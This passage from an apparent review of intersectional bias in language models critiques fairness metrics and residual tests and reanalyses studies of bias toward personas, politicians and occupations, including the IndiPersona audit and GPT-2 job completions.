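Metrics for programs that make yes-or-no decisions have a related problem. Kanubala and Valera generated five sets of 10,000 loan decisions about Black and white women and men. One set had no bias. In the others, the bias came from gender alone, from separate effects of gender and race, from their interaction alone, or from all of these together. They scored each set with four published metrics. One of these, demographic disparity, is 1 minus the ratio of the lowest subgroup approval rate to the highest.

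All four metrics were near zero for the unbiased set. They were higher for the set with two separate effects than for the set with only an interaction, and highest for the set with both. Kanubala and Valera conclude that the metrics respond more to separate effects than to interactions. The ranking only weakly supports this, because it also depends on how strong they made each bias, and they drew each dataset only once. In further runs, every metric rose steadily when they strengthened either kind of bias.

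The safer conclusion is that the metrics cannot separate combined effects from added ones, and for demographic disparity this follows from the formula. If a lender approves 60% of white men, 40% of white women, 40% of Black men and 20% of Black women, the effects add, and the metric is 1 − 20/60, or 0.67. If the lender instead approves 20% of Black women and 60% of everyone else, all of the disadvantage comes from the combination, but the metric is still 0.67.

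Kanubala and Valera's dataset with only an interaction term does not meet their own definition of purely intersectional discrimination. The definition requires an interaction with no effect of gender or race alone, averaged over the other attribute. The dataset has such an average effect, as does the second lender, who discriminates only against Black women and therefore approves 40% of women and 60% of men.

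The distinction matters in court because a claimant who faces two separate biases can complain of each. If the disadvantage comes only from the combination, the claimant's position is close to that of the plaintiffs in *DeGraffenreid*.

### The personas

Rahul and colleagues wrote IndiPersona, a set of 10,000 invented Indian people, to look for interactions in language models. Each person has a gender identity (man, woman or transgender person), an age group, a sexual orientation, a class, a religion and a caste or community. Caste is India's hereditary system of social ranks. The 31 castes and communities include Brahmins, traditionally the priests at the top of the system, and Dalits, whom higher castes long shunned as "untouchable".

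The audit assigned the personas' attributes independently, except that religion had to fit the caste. This makes the personas unlike India's population, in which caste and class are correlated, but it leaves enough personas in most combinations to measure. It also produces contradictions, such as men described as lesbian.

Each persona appears in one of 50 short scenes. In one scene, travellers wait for a ferry, and successive sentences mention that one traveller is a woman, from a Kamma family, a young adult, lower middle class, lesbian and Hindu. The model then rates how far it agrees that "This person is the life of the party". It answers 82 questions about each persona, one at a time, from questionnaires on personality, enjoyment of thinking, empathy, anxiety and depression, for a total of 820,000 answers per model. The audit covered 13 open models with up to 24 billion parameters, from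 the Gemma, Llama, Ministral, Phi and Qwen families, as well as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

### The additive residual test

The test, called ADDIS (Additive Intersectional Screen), starts with a regression that predicts a model's answers about a persona from all six attributes. The prediction is the average answer plus one shift for each of the persona's six labels, and the residual is the difference between the actual answer and the prediction. For each pair of labels, such as woman and Muslim, the test measures how far the answers about personas with both labels are, on average, from the predictions. It uses this distance instead of the distance from the average persona.

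The regression has to include all six attributes even though each test concerns only two. If more of the Muslim women than usual happened to be poor, a regression on gender and religion alone would show the effect of poverty as an interaction between the two.

In a two-by-two table, the additive prediction for one group is calculated from the other three, while a fitted prediction uses all four. In the earlier invented example of compounding, senior women got a top rating 10% of the time, against an additive prediction of 20%. A regression on four equally large groups would predict 12.5% for them, because it spreads the 10-point gap evenly, so that every group misses its prediction by 2.5 points. A residual therefore shows that the table is not additive, but it is less reliable for identifying which group departs from the pattern.

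Random variation produces some distance even without an interaction, so the test needs comparison data that show how much to expect. Auditors who use the single-attribute criterion often get these data by shuffling identities among the answers. Shuffling removes the interactions, but it also removes the separate effect of every label, and those effects make the excess positive. Almost any combination therefore looks remarkable next to data in which identity has no effect.

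ADDIS uses a method David Freedman and David Lane published in 1983. It keeps each persona's predicted answers and randomly flips the sign of the residual. If two labels interact, the residuals of personas with both labels tend to have the same sign, and random flips make them cancel out. The flips preserve the labels' separate effects and the amount of noise. The program makes 2,000 datasets this way and repeats the whole calculation on each.

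The last step corrects for the number of tests. The six attributes form 971 pairs of labels. Rahul and colleagues left out the 186 pairs of caste and religion, which they had not assigned independently, and 47 pairs of caste and class with fewer than 50 personas, leaving 738. Testing each at the usual 5% level would produce about 37 false alarms. Instead, they put all distances on a common scale, recorded the largest in each of the 2,000 datasets, and flagged a combination only if its distance exceeded 95% of these maxima. The chance of even one false alarm among the 738 should then be about 5%.

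### Error rates on simulated answers

No one knows which interactions in a model's real answers are genuine, so Rahul and colleagues measured error rates on datasets they built. They took the answers of three models, kept the separate effect of every label and scrambled the rest to make 150 datasets without interactions. In other datasets, they planted interactions by shifting every persona in a few chosen combinations of labels. The table gives the results for trait scores, with planted shifts of one standard deviation of the residuals.

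| Test | Datasets with a false flag | False flags per dataset | Planted interactions found | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion, identities shuffled | 100% | 66.1 | 48% | 6% |
| Criterion, separate effects kept | 2.7% | 0.03 | 32% | 99% |
| ADDIS | 8.7% | 0.09 | 84% | 99% |

The first row shows the usual practice, whose false flags come from the comparison data. They almost disappear with the Freedman–Lane data, but the criterion still misses two thirds of the planted interactions because it measures distance from the average persona. For example, the Muslim woman lies 5 points from the average. Adding a 2-point interaction increases her distance to 7 if it moves her further in the same direction, but only to 5.4, an increase the criterion barely detects, if it changes another trait such as extraversion.

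The simulations confirm this. For planted shifts of 0.4 standard deviations, the repaired criterion found 43% of the interactions that continued in the same direction and none of those at a right angle. ADDIS found 38% of the first kind and 53% of the second. Rahul and colleagues argue that the right-angle case is the most common, since most directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. This is true of random directions, but a real interaction may strengthen a stereotype that the separate labels already carry.

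The comparison between 84% and 32% favours ADDIS, because the planted pattern copied combinations that ADDIS had already flagged in real answers. Rahul and colleagues call it "realistic structure rather than a fair contest". In a simulation with five randomly chosen combinations and answers rounded to whole numbers, ADDIS found 30% of the planted interactions and the repaired criterion found 5%. When the interactions were twice as large, ADDIS found 78% and the repaired criterion found 69%.

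Two variants of the criterion did no better than the original. One, used in Gupta and colleagues' audit of science explanations, compares each combination with the most privileged one. The other, used in an audit of disability bias in hiring, tests whether adding a second label moves the answers further than the first did. On simulated data, both variants raised false alarms in every dataset, and about 1% of their flags were correct.

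Rounding is the main weakness of ADDIS. The figure of 0.09 false flags comes from continuous data, but models answer these questionnaires in whole numbers, and rounding alone can create interactions. On rounded data, ADDIS raised a false alarm in 20% of datasets, not counting flags in the roughly three combinations per dataset that rounding alone is expected to shift detectably. The rate is 40% if those flags count as errors, as they do under a literal reading of the study's preregistered plan.

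The other methods did worse on the same data. A separate regression for each question raised a false alarm in at least 99% of datasets, as did MAIHDA, a multilevel regression that social epidemiologists use to study intersectional groups, in 97%. When Rahul and colleagues removed the interactions created by rounding but kept the rounded noise, ADDIS's false-alarm rate fell to 4.7%. Its extra flags therefore reflect real departures from addition in the answers, though not necessarily in any judgement behind them.

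ADDIS also loses power when an interaction affects only one question, because it measures a single distance across all the questions. It found 53% of such interactions. Separate regressions found 97%, but nearly half of the interactions they flagged were false. For a study of pay or promotion, which has one outcome, an ordinary interaction term works better.

### Interactions in the models' answers

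On trait scores, ADDIS flagged an average of 22 of 738 combinations (3.0%) per model across the 13 open models. The criterion with shuffled identities flagged 52 (7.1%). Only about nine combinations per model were on both lists, so most of the combinations the criterion flagged were not interactions by ADDIS's stricter test, and the criterion missed more than half of those ADDIS flagged. The criterion's count also doesn't show how many interactions there are, because it was higher, at 66, in simulated data that had none.

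The ratio of roughly two to one holds only for trait scores. When Rahul and colleagues compared individual answers, ADDIS flagged 55 combinations on average (7.5%), ranging from 24 to 106 across models. The criterion flagged between 19 and 80. The two methods still differed in which combinations they flagged. For example, in all 13 models, ADDIS flagged heterosexual transgender people and the criterion did not.

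Many of the weaker flags are unreliable. Rahul and colleagues repeated the audit on five models with 5,000 new personas, and only about half of the flagged combinations reappeared. The new sample was half the size of the first, so the repeat audit would also have missed some real interactions.

So few interactions may seem inconsistent with *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, in which eight models answered American opinion surveys as members of particular groups. In the real surveys, two identities shifted opinions by about the sum of their separate effects. The models mostly behaved as if they had ignored one of the two identities. In 75 to 82% of comparisons, a model's errors for a combination were closer to its errors for one of the identities than to the sum of its errors for both.

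A difference in design could explain the conflict. The survey study compared personas with one label to personas with two, whereas every Indian persona has six. If each additional label weakens the others by a similar amount, that weakening is already part of every label's measured effect, and ADDIS cannot detect it. Its additive prediction describes how labels combine in a full description, which is closer to a résumé than to a single word such as "Republican".

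### Gender identity and sexual orientation

The strongest interactions in every model's trait scores involved gender identity and sexual orientation. The 12 combinations of these two attributes were under 2% of those tested but accounted for a third of all flags. ADDIS flagged both queer and heterosexual transgender people in all 13 open models, and queer men in 12. With the new personas, it again flagged both transgender groups in all five models, and queer men in at least four.

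These three findings depend on one another, because the regression spreads any misfit in one cell over the cells that share its gender or orientation. With three genders and four orientations in equal numbers, half of a cell's departure from addition remains as its own residual. A quarter appears, with the opposite sign, in each cell with the same orientation, and a sixth in each cell with the same gender. Models rated queer transgender people a median of 0.18 standard deviations more extraverted than predicted. If no other group departed from addition, queer men would be rated about 0.09 below their prediction and heterosexual transgender people about 0.06 below. The actual medians were 0.13 and 0.10 below, so more than half of each effect could be spillover.

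A check by Rahul and colleagues partly supports this. When their regression allowed the result for queer transgender people to differ from the sum of the separate effects, the effect for queer men remained significant in only 4 of the 12 models, but heterosexual transgender people still stood out.

On anxiety, the pattern looks like what the two-by-two table calls offsetting. Models gave queer transgender people lower anxiety scores than the separate effects of the two labels add up to, and the shortfall was significant in 10 of the 13 models. It was small, at 0.28 points in a typical model on a questionnaire scored from 0 to 21, and it depended on the wording of the prompts. When Rahul and colleagues reworded every prompt in two ways and retested 12 models, the shortfall appeared in 7 with the original wording, 5 with one rewording and 1 with the other. Most models still showed an interaction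 after rewording, but its direction changed, so the researchers warn against concluding from a single wording that two identities compound or cancel.

Even if the effect always ran in the same direction, whether it harmed anyone would depend on how the model was used. Underestimating a person's anxiety could harm them in a program that decides who gets treatment, but could help them in one that screens tenants.

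### Women, class and caste

The combinations most relevant to gender and status rarely interacted. The table shows in how many of the 13 open models ADDIS flagged each combination.

| Combination | Individual answers | Trait scores |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, poor working class | 4 | 1 |
| Man, poor working class | 7 | 2 |
| Transgender person, poor working class | 13 | 7 |
| Woman, ultra rich | 3 | 1 |
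| Woman, senior citizen | 4 | 0 |

ADDIS did not flag a woman of any caste in any of the 13 models, nor did it flag the Muslim woman from the opening example. But it could have missed moderate interactions. In simulations with five randomly chosen combinations, it detected about half of the interactions of 0.5 standard deviations on trait scores and a tenth of them on individual answers. The result also does not rule out an interaction between gender and seniority in hiring or pay, because the questions concern personality and mood, and the scenes give no one a job or rank.

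Caste is harder to test because it has so many values. Each combination of caste and class has about 54 personas on average, compared with 833 for gender and orientation, which makes the averages about four times as noisy. Rahul and colleagues therefore ran a more targeted experiment, using four versions of the same persona that differed only in two labels. They calculated the difference of differences within each set of four. Everything else stays fixed, so any interaction must come from the two labels. The table gives the median size of the interaction across the 13 models, with all changes in the answers combined into one distance. The last row, included for comparison, uses two small steps that they did not expect to interact.

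| Labels changed | Size of the interaction | Models in which it exceeds the yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| Man to transgender person, heterosexual to queer | 2.36 | 13 |
| Man to woman, heterosexual to queer | 0.68 | 5 |
| Brahmin to Dalit, rich to poor working class | 2.10 | 12 |
| Adult to senior citizen, middle to upper middle class | 0.47 | – |

Caste and class interacted in 12 of the 13 models, almost as strongly as gender identity and orientation did. The large audit had flagged poor working-class Dalits in only two models, and only on individual answers. Replacing "man" with "woman" had a much weaker effect than replacing it with "transgender person", which fits the small number of flags for women in the audit.

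Models rated poor Dalits as more conscientious than the separate effects of the two labels would add up to, and the difference was significant in nine models. They also rated poor Dalits as less extraverted and less neurotic than those sums, with each difference significant in eight models. If a model otherwise treats Dalits and poor people as careless, the extra conscientiousness weakens that stereotype rather than compounding it. The conscientiousness scores are not very reliable, however, because most models did not answer the scale's ten questions consistently.

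The standard is also lenient. Going from Brahmin to Dalit and from rich to poor are large steps, and large separate effects leave more room for rounding, or the ends of the answer scale, to create an interaction. Rahul and colleagues checked their three main combinations of gender identity and orientation with a regression designed for ordered answers, but they describe no such check for caste and class. Caste and class probably interact in these models, but the size of the interaction is uncertain.

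Caste and income also interacted in a different task, but in no consistent direction. In *Sima AIunty* (Naik, Kar and colleagues, 2026), language models rated possible marriages. Ratings were lower the further apart the partners' castes were, in both of the study's regressions for the combined score. At incomes of 200,000 to 400,000 rupees, the interaction with caste distance is +0.17 in one regression, which weakens the caste penalty, and −0.07 in the other, which strengthens it.

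## Politicians and other public office holders

The Indian personas had no jobs, and Honnavalli and colleagues compared junior and senior holders of a single office. Researchers can also study gender and rank in politics by comparing different offices. This fits role congruity theory more closely, because a president leads in a way that a state's senior senator does not.

Human voters seem to treat women differently depending on the office. In *The Contingent Effects of Candidate Sex on Voter Choice*, Ono and Burden (2017) showed Americans pairs of invented candidates for president or Congress, with random values on 13 attributes, including sex, party, personality and policy positions. On average, voters penalised women slightly, but the penalty came only from male voters and only in presidential contests. The difference between offices remained even though voters were told each candidate's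 traits, which suggests that stereotypes about leadership don't fully explain it. *Gender Stereotyping and the Electoral Success of Women Candidates* reports that in real US local elections, women have an average advantage over men in races for city council and a disadvantage in races for mayor. This reversal would remain whatever scale was used to measure success, although women who run for mayor may differ from those who run for council in other ways.

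No published study appears to compare how language models judge women and men as ministers, mayors, legislators or heads of government. Research on models and politicians mostly examines gender alone, or gender identity combined with a factor other than the office held.

### Words attached to politicians' names

The largest of these studies is now mainly of historical interest. In *Quantifying gender bias towards politicians in cross-lingual language models*, Stańczak, Ray Choudhury and colleagues (2023) tested 16 models, which they group into six architectures. Most were related to BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words and cannot hold a conversation. The largest model had 570 million parameters, just over a third as many as the largest GPT-2.

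The researchers took the names of about 250,000 politicians from Wikidata, a public database that volunteers edit, and used them in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. They gave each model only a name with a blank beside it, and the model ranked the words that could fill the blank. In English, they kept the 20 most probable adjectives and 20 most probable verbs for each name. They reduced every word to its dictionary form so that the feminine ending of a Spanish adjective would not count as bias.

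To find out which words go with which gender, they calculated the pointwise mutual information of a word w and a gender g:

PMI(w, g) = log [ p(w | g) / p(w) ]

Here p(w | g) is the word's share of everything the models generated for politicians of that gender, and p(w) is its share for all politicians. A score of zero means the word is as common for that gender as overall. "Divorced" scores 1.5 for women and −2.4 for men. With natural logarithms, these scores mean the word is 4.5 times as common for women as for politicians in general, and about a tenth as common for men. Subtracting the scores gives the ratio between women and men in the last column of the table.

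| Word (English models) | Score for women | Score for men | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| blonde | 1.7 | −2.2 | 49 times as common for women |
| divorced | 1.5 | −2.4 | 49 times as common for women |
| fragile | 1.7 | −2.0 | 40 times as common for women |
| beautiful | 1.5 | −1.4 | 18 times as common for women |
| bolshevik | −3.1 | 0.1 | 25 times as common for men |
| capitalist | −3.4 | 0.2 | 37 times as common for men |

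The ratio is a better guide than the scores, because only about 18% of the politicians are women. A word that the models generated only for women would score about 1.7, while one generated only for men would score just 0.2. "Blonde" and "capitalist" are both at these limits. Stańczak and colleagues conclude that words typical of men often describe women too, but the reverse is rarer. They base this on a related statistical model that also estimates whether each word is positive, negative or neutral. Men's words have low scores in that model too, and the small number of women may explain part of the asymmetry.

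In English, the models used more negative words for men than for women, while in most of the other languages they used more for women.

Larger models were not markedly more biased. Among the English models, those labelled "large" produced a share of negative words that was 3.5 percentage points higher for women than in the basic versions and no higher for men, which narrowed the gap between the genders. In the one model labelled "xxlarge", the share was 10.4 points higher for men and 1.2 points higher for women, which widened the gap. Bias did not change steadily with size, and because the English models had between 11 and 355 million parameters, these results are weak evidence about models thousands of times larger.

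Because the names belong to real people, the words associated with them may also reflect history. For example, most politicians described as Bolshevik were men. The researchers repeated the analysis for the most popular politicians, for those from countries where the language is official, and for those born before and after the baby boom, and found no significant patterns. They did not separate presidents from local councillors, but someone could still do so with the same names, because Wikidata lists the posts that many politicians have held.

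### Guessing gender from a speech

More recent evidence comes from tests of assistants. Yang, Han and Baldwin (2025), in *Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models*, linked about 22,000 speeches in the European Parliament to the speakers' recorded votes. They tested five models on 1,548 of the speeches, 41% of them by women. In one task, the model read a speech and guessed the speaker's gender.

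The error rates below follow from the published accuracy and F1 scores. F1 is a measure that combines missed cases with false alarms.

| Model | Accuracy | Women labelled as men | Men labelled as women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 60.0% | 71% | 18% |
| Mistral Large | 63.6% | 64% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.2% | 55% | 21% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 64.3% | 32% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 61.0% | 29% | 46% |

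Yang and colleagues describe a consistent tendency to mistake women for men. Llama, Mistral and Gemini clearly did this, but Claude and GPT-4o more often mistook men for women. The researchers call the proprietary models fairer because their F1 scores for women are higher, but GPT-4o also labelled nearly half of the men as women. None of the models was good at the task, since labelling every speaker a man would have been right 59% of the time.

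The researchers fine-tuned Llama and Mistral on 5,000 labelled speeches with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters, but this did not help. By the same calculation, the share of women whom Llama labelled as men rose from 71% to 88%.

The models also had to explain their guesses. In *ParlAI Vote*, a website built on the same data, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2025) analysed 792 wrong guesses that GPT-4o had made with a confidence of at least 4 out of 5. GPT-4o made only about 600 errors in total on the 1,548 test speeches, so these must come from a larger sample or from repeated runs. Among the words GPT-4o treated as signs of a man, "assertive" appeared in 515 of the explanations, "direct" in 372 and "structured" in 268. The most common signs of a woman were "emotional" (183), "personal" (156) and "empathetic" (148). Topics mattered too. "Economic" appeared in the explanations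 for 145 wrong guesses of "male" and 31 of "female", while "human rights" appeared in 3 and 65.

These words closely match the agentic and communal qualities in Eagly and Karau's theory. If the explanations are accurate, GPT-4o mistakes women for men when they talk the way people expect leaders to talk. But Lin and colleagues counted words only in the explanations for wrong guesses. Speeches in parliament are often assertive, and the word "assertive" may be just as common in explanations when GPT-4o correctly identifies a man. A model's explanation also may not reflect what produced its guess.

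### Predicting votes

In the other task, the model read the topic and the speech and predicted whether the speaker would vote for or against. Yang and colleagues ran it with no gender given, with the true gender, with every speaker labelled male, with every speaker labelled female, and with all the labels swapped. They stated the gender in a single sentence at the end of the prompt.

| Model | All labelled male | All labelled female | Difference | Mean of these two runs | Mean of true and swapped labels |
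|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 67.6% | 63.3% | −4.3 | 65.5% | 66.1% |
| Mistral Large | 77.8% | 70.6% | −7.2 | 74.2% | 75.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.3% | 81.4% | −0.9 | 81.9% | 82.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 81.4% | 78.3% | −3.1 | 79.9% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4o | 83.7% | 83.7% | −0.1 | 83.7% | 83.8% |

Every model was least accurate when all the speakers were labelled female, though for GPT-4o the difference is negligible.

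The last two columns provide a check on the rest. The all-male and all-female runs together present each speech once with each label, as do the runs with true and swapped labels. Both pairs therefore contain the same prompts, so their means should differ only by random variation in the answers. For Claude they differ by 2.2 points. If the whole discrepancy came from the all-female run, correcting it would raise that run's accuracy by 4.4 points, which is more than its apparent 3.1-point drop. Gemini's drop could disappear in the same way, but Mistral's and Llama's are too large for that. The evidence that a female label makes predictions worse is therefore reasonable for Mistral and Llama and weak for the other models.

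For Mistral and Llama, the female label reduced prediction accuracy most for votes against a proposal. Perhaps the models associate women with being more agreeable, but this is a guess. The task measures how well a model predicts a politician's position, so a wrong prediction about a woman does not mean that the model rates her less favorably.

The dataset includes each member's age, country and political group, but not positions such as committee chair or group leader. Yang and colleagues report accuracy by gender and by political group, but not for combinations of the two. They discuss age only in their reading of 200 confident errors by GPT-4o, where speakers over 70 were overrepresented. GPT-4o tended to treat formal, traditional speech as male, and so mislabelled several older women. It also tended to guess that far-left members were women and conservatives were men. These are useful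 leads, but the study gives no error rates by age and gender together.

The published example that most clearly involves a speaker's role is a woman's speech about the European Commission's accounts. She spoke as rapporteur, the member who steers a file through Parliament, and Llama labelled her a man. The researchers attributed this to her technical language and structured criticism. Being rapporteur changes how a person speaks, so sorting the errors by role would not separate the effect of the role from the effect of the style. Giving the model the same speech under different job titles would separate them.

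### Scores for invented candidates

Invented candidates avoid the problems of fame and speaking style. *Algorithmic Electability* (2026) describes an experiment in which six commercial models rated 18 candidate profiles in repeated sessions, for a total of 540 evaluations, which works out to five per profile and model. The profiles varied in sexual orientation, gender identity and leadership presentation but had the same qualifications. The models rated electability, leadership, competence, political strength and overall quality. *Algorithmic Electability and Democratic Representation* (2027), the abstract of a talk scheduled for January, appears to cover the same experiment. It reports that models often rated candidates who departed from conventional expectations of a leader as equally qualified but less electable, and that the size of the effect varied a lot between models.

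This design could show whether gender identity and leadership style interact, for instance whether a forceful manner helps a conventional candidate but hurts a gender-nonconforming one. The stated analysis compares scores across the candidate conditions but mentions no test of this interaction. If the 18 profiles include every combination of identity and style, the existing scores would be enough to estimate the interaction. The estimate would rest on few profiles, however, and asking the same model about the same profile five times reveals more about the model's randomness than about candidates in general.

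Electability ratings are also hard to interpret as a measure of bias. A model that rates a candidate as less electable may itself be biased, or it may be predicting, perhaps correctly, that voters are. The relevant baseline is how such candidates do in real elections. Equal competence ratings alongside lower electability ratings fit the second explanation somewhat better, but a party that used the electability ratings to choose its candidates would disadvantage the same people either way.

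*Artificial Judgment* (2026) comes closer to testing for an interaction, by examining whether the penalty for LGBTQ candidates depends on the policy area linked to the candidate (the economy, education, policing and crime, or national security). The models rated LGBTQ candidates as less electable in all four areas. Differences in competence ratings were smaller, and differences in leadership ratings were not significant. The electability penalty may still be larger in some areas than in others. National security is a more stereotypically masculine subject than education, but policy area does not indicate rank, because a city councillor and a president can both campaign on either subject.

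### Simulated voters and the office at stake

Outside the Senate, there is evidence that models associate gender with certain words and styles of speech, and in some cases make worse predictions about women. None of this evidence shows whether a bias against women grows or shrinks as the office becomes more powerful.

One recent experiment does include the office a candidate is running for. In *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026) replaced the human participants in six published studies with language models. One of the six was the journal version of Ono and Burden's study. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two versions of Llama. Each simulated voter had the demographic profile of a real participant and saw the same pairs of candidates, so the answers should cover women and men running for both Congress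 and the presidency.

Researchers usually summarise such an experiment with the average marginal component effect, which does not show the interaction. Here, it is the change in a candidate's chance of being chosen when only the candidate's sex changes, averaged over everything else. Suppose that real voters penalise women by 4 points in presidential contests and not at all in congressional ones, and that half of the contests are of each kind. The average effect is −2 points. Simulated voters who penalise women by 2 points in every contest would produce the same average without reproducing the interaction.

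The general results give little reason to expect the models to reproduce such an interaction. Hung and colleagues found that simulated voters sometimes got the direction of an effect right but did poorly on its size and on differences between subgroups, and that the answers varied between models. The original studies may also have been in the models' training data, which should have made the task easier. A model simulating a male independent voter predicts what such a voter would do, and its own rating of the same woman for the same office could be quite different.

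## Occupations: gender combined with ethnicity, country and class

Research on occupations comes closer to testing for interaction than research on politicians does. Researchers describe a person by two attributes, such as "the Hispanic woman", have the model name a job, and repeat this for every combination. They often claim that biases compound, but few of the studies estimate an interaction.

### The jobs GPT-2 gave to combined identities

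In *Bias Out-of-the-Box*, Kirk, Jun and colleagues (2021) had the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, complete sentences such as "The Hispanic woman works as a". They chose it because it was the most downloaded text generator on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. In 28 openings, "man" or "woman" appeared alone or with an ethnicity, a religion, a sexuality or a political leaning, and GPT-2 completed each opening 7,000 times. Another 200 openings used first names from five regions of the world, with 1,000 completions each, for a total of 396,000 completions. A program then extracted the job titles, but it found none in 11% of the sentences with "man" or "woman" and 20% of those with names.

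For each common job, Kirk and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts how likely GPT-2 is to name that job. With ethnicity as the second attribute, it is

log odds(job) = β₀ + β₁ × woman + γₑ × ethnicity e + δₑ × (woman × ethnicity e)

The reference case is "the man" with no ethnicity stated. β₁ is the effect of changing "man" to "woman", and γ for "Hispanic" is the effect of changing "man" to "Hispanic man". The interaction between gender and ethnicity, δ, is measured on the odds-ratio scale.

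The table summarises the 262 regressions. Fit is McFadden's pseudo-R², which is 0% for a regression that ignores identity and 100% for one that predicts every answer perfectly.

| Second attribute | Jobs | Gender term significant | Interaction terms significant | Fit added by gender | Fit added by interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity | 55 | 71% | 30% | 3.2 points | 0.4 points |
| Religion | 64 | 61% | 26% | 3.3 points | 0.4 points |
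| Sexuality | 72 | 61% | 31% | 3.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Political leaning | 71 | 59% | 27% | 3.5 points | 0.5 points |

Many of these interactions must be real, because about 230 of the 826 interaction terms in the regressions were significant, while chance alone would produce about 41. But together the interaction terms improve the fit only about an eighth as much as gender does. In most cases, knowing that the sentence is about a woman reveals much more about the job than knowing how her gender combines with her ethnicity or religion.

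The interaction between gender and ethnicity was significant for 38% of jobs with "Hispanic" and 36% with "Black", but only 16% with "white". GPT-2 may therefore treat a person of unstated ethnicity much like a white person.

A significant interaction is not necessarily a disadvantage. For example, GPT-2 gave 4% of Buddhist men the job of monk, and an interaction for that job does not show whether Buddhist women got worse jobs. All the sentences also follow a single pattern, and Rahul and colleagues found that rewording a prompt could reverse the direction of an interaction.

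Kirk and colleagues also conclude that GPT-2 gives women a narrower range of jobs than men, especially when the prompt adds a second attribute. The narrower range is clear, since eight jobs make up half of the answers for women, compared with 16 for men. The effect of the second attribute can be checked by comparing the share of answers taken up by each group's five most common jobs.

| Ethnicity in the prompt | Women | Men | Gap |
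|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 24% | 17 points |
| Asian | 42% | 27% | 15 points |
| Black | 44% | 29% | 15 points |
| Hispanic | 48% | 33% | 15 points |
| White | 44% | 25% | 19 points |

Hispanic women have the narrowest range of occupations, so the single-attribute criterion would flag them. But "Hispanic" narrows the range slightly more for men than for women, and the gender gap is widest among white people. The effects of gender and ethnicity therefore roughly add. The Gini coefficient, the study's other measure of concentration, gives the same result for ethnicity. By that measure, the gender gap widens when gender is combined with religion or sexuality, but shrinks when it is combined with political leaning.

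First names had much less effect than labels. For names from every region, "writer" and "consultant" were the two most common jobs for both women and men. A test with explicit labels may therefore overstate the effect on a résumé that gives only a name.

### Comparison with the US labour market

Kirk and colleagues matched 44 of the 50 jobs GPT-2 produced most often to occupations in US labour statistics for 2019. GPT-2's share of women was on average 8.7 percentage points above the real share in occupations where women hold less than a quarter of the jobs, and 6.5 points below it where they hold more than three quarters. By this measure, jobs are less divided by gender in GPT-2's output than in the real labour market.

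But GPT-2 also crowds women into too few jobs. The top five jobs account for 41% of its answers for women, against 17% of women in the US workforce. For men the figures are 24% and 14%. For example, GPT-2 gave nursing as the job for 11% of women, when the real share is about 4%. This is compatible with the first finding, which concerns who holds a given job rather than which jobs a given group holds.

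The comparison is much weaker for combined identities. The statistics give the share of women and the share of each ethnic group in an occupation, but not the share of women within each ethnic group, so Kirk and colleagues assumed that this share is the same in every group. An occupation that is 40% female and 10% Black is therefore counted as 4% Black women, even if the true figure is 2% or 7%. This baseline contains no interaction between gender and ethnicity, so it cannot be used to test whether GPT-2's interactions reproduce real ones.

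They report that GPT-2 is especially accurate for Asian and Black workers, based on its small squared errors for these groups. But errors tend to be small whenever the shares are small, as they are here. The rank correlation between GPT-2's figures and the real ones does not have this problem, and it is lowest for Asian workers (0.43) and Black workers (0.50) and highest for white workers (0.66).

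### Country and gender in job advice

In *Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses*, Forcada Rodríguez, Perez-de-Viñaspre and colleagues (2025) used a more natural task. A user explains that a friend has lost a job and must find a new one or return to a country such as Colombia, then asks what work the friend should look for. The prompts vary the friend's country of origin (25 countries), current country of residence and pronoun. The English pronouns are "he", "she", "they" and "xe", a newer gender-neutral pronoun. The Spanish and German prompts each use one masculine, one feminine and two non-binary forms.

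The five models belong to Meta's Llama family or derive from it, and each has 7 or 8 billion parameters. Llama 2 and Llama 3 are base models, while Alpaca and Llama 3 Instruct were trained further to follow instructions. Latxa is Llama 2 with extra training on Basque. Three wordings, repeated 50 times for each country and pronoun, give 15,000 prompts per model and host country, and 300,000 in total. Only the two Llama 3 models answered in Spanish and German.

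Another language model sorted the suggested jobs into 22 categories, and human checkers agreed with it on 88% of a sample. Forcada Rodríguez and colleagues then measured how far the answers were from an equal distribution across groups. They acknowledge that equal shares may not be the right ideal, since countries differ in the workers they need.

The study's main claim is that a model can look balanced by gender and by country while treating particular combinations of the two very differently. The clearest example is Latxa's advice for people from Canada. Latxa often suggested high-status work such as project management for people described with masculine pronouns, and it suggested caregiving and cleaning for those described with feminine pronouns. The study gives no percentages for this example, but invented ones show what would have to be true for the claim to hold.

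| Share of suggestions that are managerial | He | She | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Another country | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| Average | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Here women and men get the same share of managerial suggestions overall, and so do the two countries. An audit of gender or country alone would show no gap, yet Canadian women are 40 points behind Canadian men. The gap disappears from the average only because women lead in the other country, as the second row shows. In the terms of the two-by-two table, this is a reversal.

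The study describes the case in the first row but reports no country like the one in the second. Latxa was not at gender parity either, since "she" hardly appears in some of its job categories. The Canadian example therefore shows a gender gap within one country, and the gap could be just as large in the other 24. Forcada Rodríguez and colleagues write that the biases are "not simply additive but compounded", but they do not compare any combination with an additive prediction, so it is unknown whether the difference they found between groups includes an interaction.

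The evidence on instruction tuning is stronger. Llama 3 Instruct had the lowest bias scores in every condition, and its ratio of pronouns was nearly the same in all job categories. Part of the improvement may come from the amount of data, because the base models named far fewer jobs and small counts can look uneven by chance. In English, the totals ranged from 7,837 jobs for one model to 281,124 for another. Spread over 22 categories, 25 countries and four pronouns, that is about 4 jobs per combination for the first model and 128 for the second. The result for gender alone is more reliable, because even the smallest total leaves about 90 jobs for each combination of category and pronoun.

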